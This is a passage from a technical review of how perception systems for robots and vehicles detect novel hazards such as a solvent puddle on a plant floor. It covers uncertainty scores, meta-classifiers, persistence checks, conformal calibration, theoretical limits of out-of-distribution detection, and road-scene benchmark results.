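|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8,068 → 290 | 191 → 308 |
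| 0.5 | 1,215 → 145 | 415 → 447 |
| 0.7 | 135 → 21 | 879 → 881 |

A stricter threshold also removes false regions, but it misses more obstacles than adding the second model does. At 0.6 without the second model, 327 false regions remained and the system missed 613 obstacles. A sensitive threshold of 0.3 followed by the second model left fewer false regions and missed fewer obstacles. The second model still discarded many real obstacles. The published scores imply that there were about 1,660 in all, so adding it raised the share missed from about 12% to 19%.

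These results may overstate the method's performance, because Chan and colleagues tested the second model on each region after training it on all the others from the same image collection. The model therefore had examples of how large, compact and uncertain these obstacles typically are. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) replaces the logistic regression with a neural network, but still trains it on known OOD objects. A plant operator without pictures of spills would have to train on something else, such as dropped tools, and the model could then classify a puddle as a false alarm because it doesn't resemble them.

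Meta-classification has also worked very well for finding mistakes on known classes. Küchler, Kröll and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation*, used it on photographs of damaged cars from insurance claims. Their network labelled 70 body parts and often mistook dirt or reflections for parts. They trained the meta-classifier, built from decision trees, on about 3,000 photographs to recognise regions where no more than half the pixels had the right label. On about 1,000 other photographs, it separated these regions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.915. Without the region's size and predicted class as inputs, the AUROC was 0.89.

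Removing the bad regions cut the number of wrong segments by 77%. The average number of wrongly reported classes per photograph fell from 6.3 to 1.4, while the number of correct ones fell only from 11.2 to 10.6. However, if a rejected region lay entirely inside a single other segment, the program gave it that segment's label. This is sensible for a reflection on a car door. On a walkway, the same rule would relabel a rejected puddle surrounded by floor as floor, deleting it from the map. A hazard detector has to keep such a region and report it.

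### Rare hazards and frequent checks

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if hazards are rare enough. Suppose the robot's camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 in an hour, and ten of them show a hazard. The detector flags 95% of the hazard frames and 5% of the others:

$$\text{true alarms} = 0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 0.05 \times 35{,}990 \approx 1{,}800$$

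$$\text{precision} = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 1{,}800} \approx 0.5\%$$

An operator would receive a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.026%, nearly 200 times lower. Chan and colleagues' best setting is far from that. It left 290 false regions in 1,203 images, or about one for every four images, without counting any in the background. At ten frames a second, that would be more than 8,000 false regions an hour.

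### Checking persistence

A puddle stays in place while the robot looks at it, so an obvious way to reduce false alarms is to require several flagged frames in a row. If false alarms in different frames were independent, two in a row would occur with probability 0.05², or 0.25%, which is 90 times an hour. Three in a row would occur 4.5 times an hour. If the ten hazard frames were consecutive, the detector would still almost certainly flag three in a row.

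But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and their errors often have the same cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors from rain can be independent from frame to frame, but a reflective car body will cause the same error in every frame. Glare on a polished factory floor would also cause repeated errors.

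If each of two frames has a false alarm probability of *p*, and the false alarms have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability of both is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.05, the number of false pairs in an hour rises quickly with the correlation.

| Correlation between neighbouring frames | False pairs per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 945 |
| 0.9 | 1,630 |

The same arithmetic limits the benefit of installing two perception systems in a car. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), even a correlation of 0.01 between the two systems' errors limits the reduction in rare errors to a factor of about 100, and correlations that low are seldom found in nature.

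One benefit of correlation is that false alarms come in clusters. If the 1,800 false frames come from 60 patches of glare or steam, each flagged continuously for three seconds, a system that reports each patch once will raise 60 false alarms an hour. That is still a lot for one real hazard, and requiring ten flagged frames in a row would not remove any of them. If the detector flags each frame of a real hazard independently with a probability of 0.95, the same rule would miss 40% of hazards that are visible for only ten frames.

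To report each patch once, the program has to match regions across frames. In the 2023 video study, Shoeb and colleagues matched regions if they overlapped enough and their centres were close. They bridged gaps with a fitted line and discarded anything tracked for fewer than ten frames. Their tracker relies on consecutive frames being similar, which they may not be when the camera is on a walking robot. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (2022) uses similar tracking and then clusters objects that look alike. In a plant, such clusters could show an operator that one kind of false alarm keeps recurring.

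Measured gains from using several frames vary. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path. Requiring flags in two consecutive frames raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Requiring three cut recall to 0.44 without improving precision further. Accepting flags in any two of three frames gave lower precision and recall than using a single frame. The test had only 92 cases. For *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for 3D object detectors, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false alarm rate at 95% recall only from 0.83 to 0.77.

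### Setting the threshold

Engineers can choose a threshold by testing several on labelled examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a car in a driving simulator in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*. The car's detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score, and the system flags any box that scores below the threshold as possibly unknown. They chose the threshold with the highest sum of two recalls: the share of known objects that the system accepts and the share of unknown objects that it flags. On the validation set used to choose the threshold, recall was 0.83 for known objects and 0.71 for unknown ones.

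On a test set with different kinds of unknown objects, recall rose to 0.89 for known objects but fell to 0.61 for unknown ones. These figures are a better guide to performance on a new hazard than the first pair, because the unknown objects in this test set had no influence on the threshold. The rule also weights both recalls equally, however rare unknown objects are. At a recall of 0.89, 11% of known objects trigger a false alarm, so a robot that passes 300 known objects on its round would raise about 33 false alarms.

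Conformal calibration sets the threshold to guarantee a limit on the average error. In a simple version, engineers collect scores from *n* familiar images not used in training and choose a tolerable false alarm rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 99 images and a rate of 5%, it is the 95th lowest score. The guarantee requires a new familiar image to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that the order of the 100 images carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

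This guarantee holds for any network and any score, even random numbers, so it does not show that a detector is useful.

Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, apply the method to labels. Each pixel receives every label with a probability of at least $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a puddle pixel with probabilities of 0.76 for floor, 0.17 for machine, 0.06 for pipe and 0.01 for person would receive both floor and machine. The number of labels per pixel then serves as an uncertainty map. To set $\lambda$, they use *n* held-out images and take the smallest value for which

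$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\hat R_n$ is the average loss on the held-out images, for example the share of pixels whose true label is missing, and *B* is the largest possible loss. With 99 images, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 5%, $\hat R_n$ may be at most about 4%. The difference allows for the small number of images. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new images, so the loss on a particular image can be much higher.

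A novel hazard breaks this guarantee in two ways. The puddle's true label is not on the list, so even a set of all four labels would omit it. A picture with a new kind of hazard is also not exchangeable with pictures of an ordinary plant. Calibration on familiar images can limit false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any minimum share of novel hazards. Engineers could add pictures of hazards to the calibration set, but the guarantee would then extend only to hazards like those.

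Steam or new lamps can also break exchangeability when there is no hazard. Video adds another difficulty because a thousand consecutive frames of one corridor contain much less information than a thousand unrelated pictures.

A per-frame limit on false alarms is also of little use to an operator, because a 5% limit allows 1,800 false alarms in 36,000 frames. Some monitors instead limit false alarms over a whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses earlier successful runs to calibrate a separate threshold for each moment of a robot's task, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs will contain a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence over time to limit the probability of any false alarm in an episode, as long as the safety condition under test holds. Neither method limits how many failures the monitor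 misses.

*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) builds a segmentation pipeline on conformal calibration. The pipeline fine-tunes a network to output evidence and computes the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of every pixel. For each predicted class, it finds the loosest thresholds that keep the error rate among accepted calibration pixels within a target. A new pixel keeps its label only if both uncertainties are below their thresholds. Otherwise, the pipeline marks it as uncertain.

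The study tested three networks on street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon, with the classes path, object and background. All three labelled about 96% or 97% of pixels correctly. But SegFormer correctly labelled only 59% of the path pixels, and its error rate for that class stayed high after calibration because its uncertainty predicted these errors poorly. Stricter thresholds can raise the error rate among accepted pixels if they mostly reject uncertain pixels that were labelled correctly.

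Mask2Former was the most accurate network, but its average epistemic uncertainty was almost the same for correct pixels (0.222) as for wrong ones (0.224). DINOv2 averaged 0.034 on correct pixels and 0.078 on wrong ones, and its filtering worked better. On everyday photographs from COCO, uncertainty matched errors less closely and the thresholds were less effective, so the paper recommends recalibration whenever conditions change. The Lisbon test could not include anything outside the class list, because the "object" and "background" classes cover everything that is not path.

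### Acting on an alarm

A precision of 0.5% means about 190 false alarms for every real one. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if missing a hazard does more than about 190 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. That could be true when the response is to slow down or take a second look, but rarely when it is to evacuate. A robot can therefore use a low threshold for looking again and a higher one for stopping, and call an operator if the second look is inconclusive.

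Chen and colleagues add a test of whether the uncertainty affects the route. Their car treats an unknown object as an obstacle and plans a path around it. It then simulates plausible versions of the scene to estimate how much resolving the uncertainty would improve the plan. The car queries a larger model in the cloud only if it expects the answer to arrive in time and the improvement to outweigh the cost and delay. On a simulated course of about 110 metres with four unknown objects, the car queried the cloud model twice and finished in 22.4 seconds, compared with four queries and 24.1 seconds for a car that sent one every five seconds.

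This saves computation for a car, but the criterion is too narrow for an inspection robot. The planner's cost depends on how closely the vehicle follows its intended path and how smoothly it moves. A solvent puddle two metres from the route would change neither, so the robot would not investigate it.

A second look is most informative from another position, because the next frame from the same spot will probably contain the same glare, while a view from the side may not. *Co-GLANCE* (Podolinsky, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) combines a drone with a four-legged ground robot. A small model on the drone marks areas large enough to hide a person, such as the ground under a tree, and selects which robot should inspect them. If that choice is uncertain, both robots go. If the drone detects a person with low confidence, the ground robot moves in for a closer view.

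The team used 126 held-out examples to set the confidence threshold for detecting people, aiming for a 90% probability that no more than 20% of accepted detections would be wrong. On 30 test examples, the threshold reduced the error rate among accepted detections from 36% to 20%, but it rejected half of all detections. Each rejection triggers a request for a closer view, so the lower error rate requires a lot of travel.

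Co-GLANCE looks for people and hidden areas rather than novel hazards, and a puddle confidently labelled as floor would not prompt a visit from the second robot. If the puddle did raise an alarm, the second robot's closer picture would still go through a model with no puddle class. The second robot would be more useful if it carried a different sensor, such as the gas detector on ANYmal X, or sent its picture to an operator.

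## Why a novel hazard can receive a confident label

Thresholds, persistence checks and second looks can catch a hazard only if it raises the uncertainty score, so they miss a puddle that the model confidently labels as floor. The scores are also hard to interpret, partly because engineers use them to answer three different questions.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

An operator may want to know whether the camera shows something unfamiliar, whether the model's label is wrong, or whether the thing in view is dangerous. The answers often differ, as some cases from the imaginary plant show.

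| Case | Unfamiliar? | Wrong label? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sign on a wall, labelled machine | yes | yes | no |
| Known pump under new lamps, labelled machine | yes | no | no |
| Worker half hidden by a railing, as in many training images, labelled machine | no | yes | yes |
| Familiar pipe leaking a colourless gas, labelled pipe | no | no | yes |
| Solvent puddle, labelled floor | yes | yes | yes |

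A perfect novelty detector would flag the harmless sign and pump but miss the worker and the leaking pipe. A detector that caught every wrong label would find the worker but still miss the leak, because "pipe" is the correct label. Detecting the leak would require a gas sensor or other evidence of it.

Uncertainty scores measure none of the three properties directly and can only serve as a proxy for them.

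### Features the model has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to judging novelty with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A network that separates cats from dogs needs only the features in which cats and dogs differ. An aeroplane that shares some of those features with one of them can get a confident label despite looking like neither. In the plant, a network could recognise floor because it is flat, horizontal and low in the image, and the puddle is all of these too. Its wet sheen would distinguish it from the floor, but training favours features that help to separate the four classes, and the sheen does not.

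Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly labelled 95% of new pictures from these classes. But its features for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

They then examined larger networks trained on ImageNet. To estimate the best result that any feature-based method could achieve, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the harder collections of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Irrelevant features caused further errors. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised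 AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that helped with one collection could make detection worse on others. An engineer who selects features using images of dropped tools might therefore make the detector less sensitive to spills.

Uncertainty scores were high for many familiar ImageNet pictures because these pictures show several objects and have more than one correct label. The scores separated them from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the classes, had about the same uncertainty as familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

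The usual remedies have limits too. In one test, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on altered images of known things by more than 10%, which would matter in a plant with steam and changing light. Li and colleagues also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

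Their case against epistemic uncertainty is less convincing. They argue that this uncertainty would vanish with unlimited familiar data, although unfamiliar things would still exist. Detection did get worse in their experiment as the training set grew, but they trained only a final linear layer on fixed features, and enough data can determine every weight in such a layer. Whole networks trained separately may still differ on inputs absent from the training data, although they can also share errors, as they did in the wine experiment.

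Uncertainty can still be a useful proxy, even though no formula can recover a difference that the features leave out. Several of the scores described earlier found road obstacles far better than chance. The best-case estimate came from a linear classifier on the last layer's features, and a more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might separate more of the images. The critique is strongest for hazards that resemble a known class in every respect that mattered in training. Clear solvent on a floor fits that description much better than a mattress on a road.

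### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common type of network, confidence eventually rises rather than falls as an input moves further from the training data.

A network built from ReLU functions divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are an affine function of the input *x*:

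$$z = Vx + a$$

As *x* is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the input moves outwards in a straight line, crosses a limited number of borders and then stays in one region. Within that region, every logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless the two fastest-growing logits have the same rate, the gap between them widens without limit. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the largest probability approaches 1.

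With two classes, the logits in the last region might be $0.5\alpha + 1$ for floor and $0.3\alpha + 2$ for machine.

| $\alpha$ | Floor logit | Machine logit | Probability of floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 16 | 11 | 0.993 |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 0.9999 |

The proof requires the network to be piecewise affine, which includes networks built from the usual convolution, pooling and ReLU layers but not transformers such as SegFormer. It also requires that no two rows of *V* are identical in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. The result then holds for almost every starting input if inputs can grow without bound.

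That last condition fails for photographs, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a photograph by $\alpha$ makes it brighter only until its pixels reach the maximum, and an ordinary photograph of a puddle is far from that extreme. So the theorem does not explain why a particular puddle gets a confident label, but it does refute the general assumption that a network must become less confident as inputs become stranger.

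The theorem is about probabilities, and energy can behave differently. If the largest logit rises along the line, energy falls and the input looks increasingly familiar. If all the logits fall, energy rises and would indicate an unfamiliar input even as the probability approaches 1.

Radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training examples, avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples. For ReLU networks on images, they propose training the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes when shown noise. This lowered confidence on both noise and unrelated photographs, but noise is an even less specific stand-in for a spill than the everyday objects used in outlier exposure.

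### What familiar data cannot settle

Another approach is to model how common each kind of input is among the familiar data and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues use a simple example to show why even a perfect model of this kind may not be the best detector. In plant terms, suppose the brightness of ordinary floor patches follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the brightness of spills follows the same curve centred on 2. The best detector ranks patches from brightest to darkest and has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector based on a perfect model of ordinary floor has an AUROC of 0.86, because it flags values far from 0 on either side, including unusually dark patches that are almost never spills.

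The second detector performs worse because it does not use the fact that spills are bright. If spills were dark and centred on −2, the best ranking would be the reverse. The images of ordinary floor would be the same in both cases, so a method that learns only from them has to produce the same detector for both and cannot match the best detector in each, however many floor images it gets.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study this difficulty in general using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which asks whether an algorithm with enough data will, with high probability, come close to the best available solution. They derive a necessary condition for OOD detection to be learnable and prove that it is not learnable in several scenarios. The proofs do not show that detection always fails, and Fang and colleagues note that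 some of the conditions the proofs rely on may not hold in practice. They also give theoretical support for some existing methods.

The problem in the brightness example is that floors and spills can have the same value. If all ordinary values lay between −1 and 1 and all spills outside that range, a detector could flag everything outside the range it had seen. It would need many floor images to locate the edge precisely enough to catch a spill at 1.01, but far fewer to catch one at 3.

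*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) builds on this distinction. It finds that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of data needed may depend on the case. But a plant operator does not know in advance how closely the next hazard will resemble the floor, so they cannot say how many images are enough. Any guarantee of detection requires an assumption about the hazards, such as a minimum difference from everything familiar.

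### Looking for errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should look for wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its prediction *f*(*x*) equals the true answer $\Omega(x)$:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A good monitor accepts everything in this set and nothing else. This target is clearer than "unfamiliar". When the team brightened test pictures in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the pictures became out-of-distribution, but each prediction was either right or wrong.

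The team then simulated a perfect novelty detector using the known origin of each test image. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar classes. It raised no false alarms in these tests, since any label for an object outside the class list is wrong. In tests with altered images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions.

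The 7% depends on how many novel objects the tests contained, and in a plant they would be much rarer. If 10 of 10,000 images show a novel hazard, and the model is wrong on all 10 and on 5% of the others, it makes about 510 errors. A perfect novelty detector would find only 10 of them, or 2%, which strengthens the case for monitoring errors. But an error monitor that found the 500 familiar errors and missed all 10 novel hazards would still have a recall of 98%. A test of an error monitor therefore has to report results for novel hazards separately, because the overall recall could hide missed novel hazards, the most important failures.

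Which monitor looks best can depend on whether the goal is to detect errors or novelty. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. Outside-the-Box, which flags features that lie outside boxes drawn around the training features, had clearly the highest recall for errors but did not stand out in the novelty comparison. Leaving out training images that the network had misclassified raised the mean recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77. The drop in precision was statistically significant but very small, and precision rounded to 0.68 in both cases. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same goal as Guérin and colleagues and notes that training sets often contain images that the network misclassifies.

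### Walls that become columns

A perception system can be as completely wrong about a known kind of object as about a new one. Yang studied networks that label laser scans for construction robots in *Cut a Wall, See a Wall* (2026). The main tests used artificial rooms with five classes: slab, column, beam, wall and stair. In the training scans, parts of one column were missing, as if something had blocked the scanner's view. The harder test scans lacked whole regions of the room.

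Both networks did well when the missing parts were like those in training, with an mIoU of 0.85 to 0.96. When whole regions were missing, mIoU fell to 0.15 to 0.27 in rooms with a fixed layout and 0.36 to 0.72 in rooms with varied layouts. The errors were concentrated in one class. In one set of fixed-layout scans, a network labelled 70% of all points as column, although columns made up only 15%. When Yang removed the wall behind a column, the network could label the column as wall, in one case at all 188 of its points. In one test with varied layouts, for 116 of 151 walls, the network correctly labelled fewer than a tenth of the wall points in the scan.

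Yang then gave the networks 14 additional numbers for each point, such as how flat the surrounding surface was, how vertical it was and how high it stood above the floor. These features removed 64% to 100% of the whole-object losses in every run. On real indoor scans, the number of lost walls fell from 10 to 0. Lost columns fell from 18 to 8, which could be chance, and lost beams fell only from 27 to 23.

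Adding the harder kind of missing region to the training scans also helped a great deal, but more objects were still lost than with the geometric features. This approach also requires engineers to anticipate what will block the view.

Yang describes the wrong labels as confident, but the study reports no probabilities or other measure of uncertainty. It therefore shows that a network can completely misidentify a known object, but not that entropy or an ensemble would have missed the change. This would be easy to check, since such networks also output class probabilities.

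The study suggests how these errors arise. Yang shuffled one group of features at a time in the improved network and measured how much recall dropped. The network relied on whatever had been a stable clue in training, which was position in fixed rooms. When positions varied, it identified walls mainly by features related to flatness. A plant's floor is also always in about the same place, so a model that relies on position would tend to label whatever lies there as floor.

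### Confidence and risk

Even a well-founded confidence score describes only an object's label, and the object's danger depends on other things. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) used a four-legged robot in an indoor laboratory. The robot sent camera images to a central computer, where a vision-language model listed the objects in view with a confidence value for each. They recorded these values and a risk score that the system calculated for every decision cycle.

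Over 794 cycles, the lowest confidence in a cycle had a correlation of only 0.30 with the risk score and accounted for about 9% of its variation. The distance to the nearest obstacle had a correlation of −0.61 and accounted for 37%. The risk score was the system's own estimate rather than a record of harm. The cycles came from 65 seconds of recordings, so many were nearly identical, and the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

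The positive sign of the first correlation matters more than its size. Higher confidence went with higher risk, probably because the model recognised people best and people came closest to the robot. The model's average confidence was 0.87 for people at 0.9 metres and 0.61 for cabinets at 1.0 metre. A rule that set wider safety margins for less certain detections would have kept the robot further from cabinets than from people.

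One recording showed a descending stairwell. The system listed no obstacles, so the collision check passed in all 361 cycles. A separate check stopped the robot every time because it required the path to stay on floor that the system had identified as safe to cross. An undetected hazard has no confidence value, so low confidence cannot flag it. The same would be true of a puddle that an object detector missed.

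### Predicting what a detector will miss

A second model can learn to predict when the first will be wrong. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, would miss people. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed anyone in it, and safe otherwise. The monitor takes internal features from YOLOv8 and from DINO, a general-purpose image network, and converts each set into a list of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects an image if the angle between the lists is too large.

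On everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor's threshold set to reject 5% of safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The rate rose because the monitor removed images in which YOLOv8, itself unchanged, was likely to miss someone. Three novelty detectors used in the same way reached at most 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than chance, compared with 0.93 for the monitor. This supports the view of Guérin and colleagues that novelty is a poor guide to errors on familiar images.

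The monitor had an advantage over the novelty detectors in this comparison because only the monitor learned from examples of misses. A classifier trained on the same examples reached 69.1% with only DINO's features and 83.7% with both sets of features. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the two networks and training on known misses, and the angle added less than one percentage point.

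The advantage was smaller on new kinds of images. Across six collections of drawings, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad weather, recall among accepted images rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, while a nearest-neighbour novelty detector reached 32.8%. On the bad-weather images, the closest of these to conditions in a plant, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The 85% given in the paper's conclusion for both familiar and new kinds of images contradicts its own results.

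A plant could use such a monitor to reduce the chance that a worker goes undetected. It could not train a monitor for novel hazards in the same way, because that would require images in which someone had marked the hazards the detector missed.

### Confidence in one surface, checked by depth

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, avoid the fixed class list by asking only whether each pixel belongs to the road. They use SAM 2, a general segmentation model that outlines whatever a user indicates with points or a box. Three points near the bottom of the image mark the road, two near the top mark what is not road, and a box covers the lower 70%. SAM 2 outputs one road logit *z* per pixel, which they convert into a novelty score:

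$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.02 and a logit of −2 gives 0.88. Because road is the only class, a pixel can be rejected as road without being assigned to another class. A plant robot could similarly classify each pixel as clear walkway or not.

A second network estimates depth from the same photograph. For each suspicious region, the program compares the region's median depth with that of the road immediately around it. If the two depths are almost identical, it discards the region as a marking, shadow or manhole cover.

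On RoadObstacle21, where the objects lie on the road, the method's average precision was 0.51 and its FPR95 was 0.04. The best average precision among seven other methods was 0.31. The team used both published pretrained networks without further training. On RoadAnomaly21, where many of the objects are off the road, the method's average precision was only 0.15, about half that of maximum softmax probability.

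Most of the benefit came from SAM 2 and how the team prompted it. On LostAndFound, average precision rose from 0.04 with a single point to 0.71 with the full set of points and the box. The depth check affects only whole regions. It raised their F1 score from 0.23 to 0.34 on one set of street videos, but only from 0.489 to 0.496 on LostAndFound.

The depth check might make the program discard the puddle for being level with the floor, even if SAM 2 gave it a high score. Varghese and colleagues say their depth criterion does not handle spills and other flat things well, and argue that these usually matter less to a vehicle than objects that stick out. In a chemical plant, a spill can matter more. A plant could use depth to add alarms but not to cancel them. Depth estimated from the same photograph is also only partly independent evidence, because glare could cause errors in both networks. A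 laser scanner or gas sensor would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

### Unfamiliar to which training data?

Models such as SAM 2 learn from far more images than any plant could collect. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) ask what it could mean to be out-of-distribution for the internet. Engineers who adopt such a model can seldom inspect its training data. Sinha and colleagues also consider ensembles of models this large computationally infeasible.

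Whether a hazard is novel depends on what it is compared with. A model pretrained on internet images has almost certainly processed pictures of puddles. If engineers then train it to label floor, machine, person and pipe, a puddle is still not on the class list and may also be abnormal at that site. For hazard detection, the class list and the site's normal state are more useful references than the pretraining data.

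Pretraining can supply features that distinguish wet floor from dry, but a detector still has to give those features enough weight. Li and colleagues tested the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale data, on ImageNet pictures and similar-looking pictures from other classes. A linear classifier given both kinds of picture still had an error of more than 5%. The best practical score did considerably worse, and much of the difference came from features irrelevant to the task.

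A scene can also be dangerous even when every object in it is familiar. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a blanket left on a space heater, where both objects are ordinary but the combination is dangerous. They conclude that uncertainty alone is unlikely to capture every safety-critical situation. They also note that a robot cannot reason about hazards its sensors do not detect.

Internet-scale training also makes test results harder to interpret. Researchers can leave mattresses and deer off a model's class list, but the model may have processed thousands of pictures of both during pretraining. Good results on them could overstate how well the model would detect a chemical residue or a broken fitting that few people have ever photographed.

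## What tests on road scenes have shown

Most public tests of novelty detection use pictures of roads, so mattresses and deer are common test objects. Driving researchers have plenty of labelled images, and many collections share the 19 classes of Cityscapes, so a team can train on one collection and test on another. Researchers can also stage road hazards safely, but they can't spill acid in a working plant for a test. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) put objects such as a computer monitor on quiet roads while a spotter at each end watched for traffic. They also cite an estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, which shows why such tests are needed.

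### Choosing the objects and the pixels

The 19 Cityscapes classes, such as road, car, person and vegetation, are the known classes in most road benchmarks. Fishyscapes opened in 2019 as the first public benchmark for detecting objects outside the known classes. One part consists of Cityscapes scenes with cows, sofas and aeroplanes pasted in from everyday photographs. Another part used objects from the web and changed over time, so that nobody could tune a detector to a fixed set. Some early detectors reacted to traces of the pasting, so the organisers improved the blending and later also pasted in known objects such as cars, which a detector should not flag. A third part has 275 real test photographs from LostAndFound, an older collection showing small objects on German streets.

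*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs and has two tasks. The anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 images containing 26 types of unknown object, which can appear anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, had 327 images at its launch and 31 types of object, all on the road. Some later papers count 412 images because they include a further 85 showing night scenes and extreme weather.

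In principle, the obstacle task covers any object in the way, including known ones such as a car parked across the lane, while the anomaly task covers objects that fit no known class, even those out of the way, such as a cow in a field. The obstacle task doesn't require deciding whether a rickshaw counts as a car, and it suits a robot that only needs to detect whether its path is clear. In practice, the team chose obstacles that also fit no known class, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, so the obstacle track provides little evidence about detecting known objects in the way.

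Both tracks exclude some pixels from scoring, including mountains, street lights and anything ambiguous on the anomaly track, and everything beyond the road on the obstacle track. The labelling rules also count patches of road that look different from the rest as drivable. A film of oil would probably fall under that rule, so an alarm there would count as false.

Average precision (AP) is hard to compare between the tracks because unknown pixels are much rarer on the obstacle track. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.14 on the anomaly track and 0.003 on the obstacle track.

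### Missed objects behind good pixel scores

The benchmark scores connected regions as well as pixels. For each true region, it divides the overlap with the prediction by their combined area, excluding pixels that belong to other true regions. For example, if a detector marks two boxes of 100 pixels each and the 10 pixels between them as one region, the ordinary overlap score for each box is 100/210, or 0.48. The adjusted score is 100/110, or 0.91, so the detector gets credit for finding both. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if too few of its pixels lie on true objects.

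The table gives some of the launch results. The object F1 score is an average over several overlap thresholds.

| Method | Anomaly: AP | FPR95 | Object F1 | Obstacle: AP | FPR95 | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| MC dropout | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
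| Entropy after outlier exposure | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The ensemble did worse than a single softmax prediction on all six measures. This result counts heavily against using disagreement to detect unlisted objects, since most of the evidence for ensembles came from whole images, medical scans or changed conditions. But the methods may not have used identical networks, so some of the gap could have other causes.

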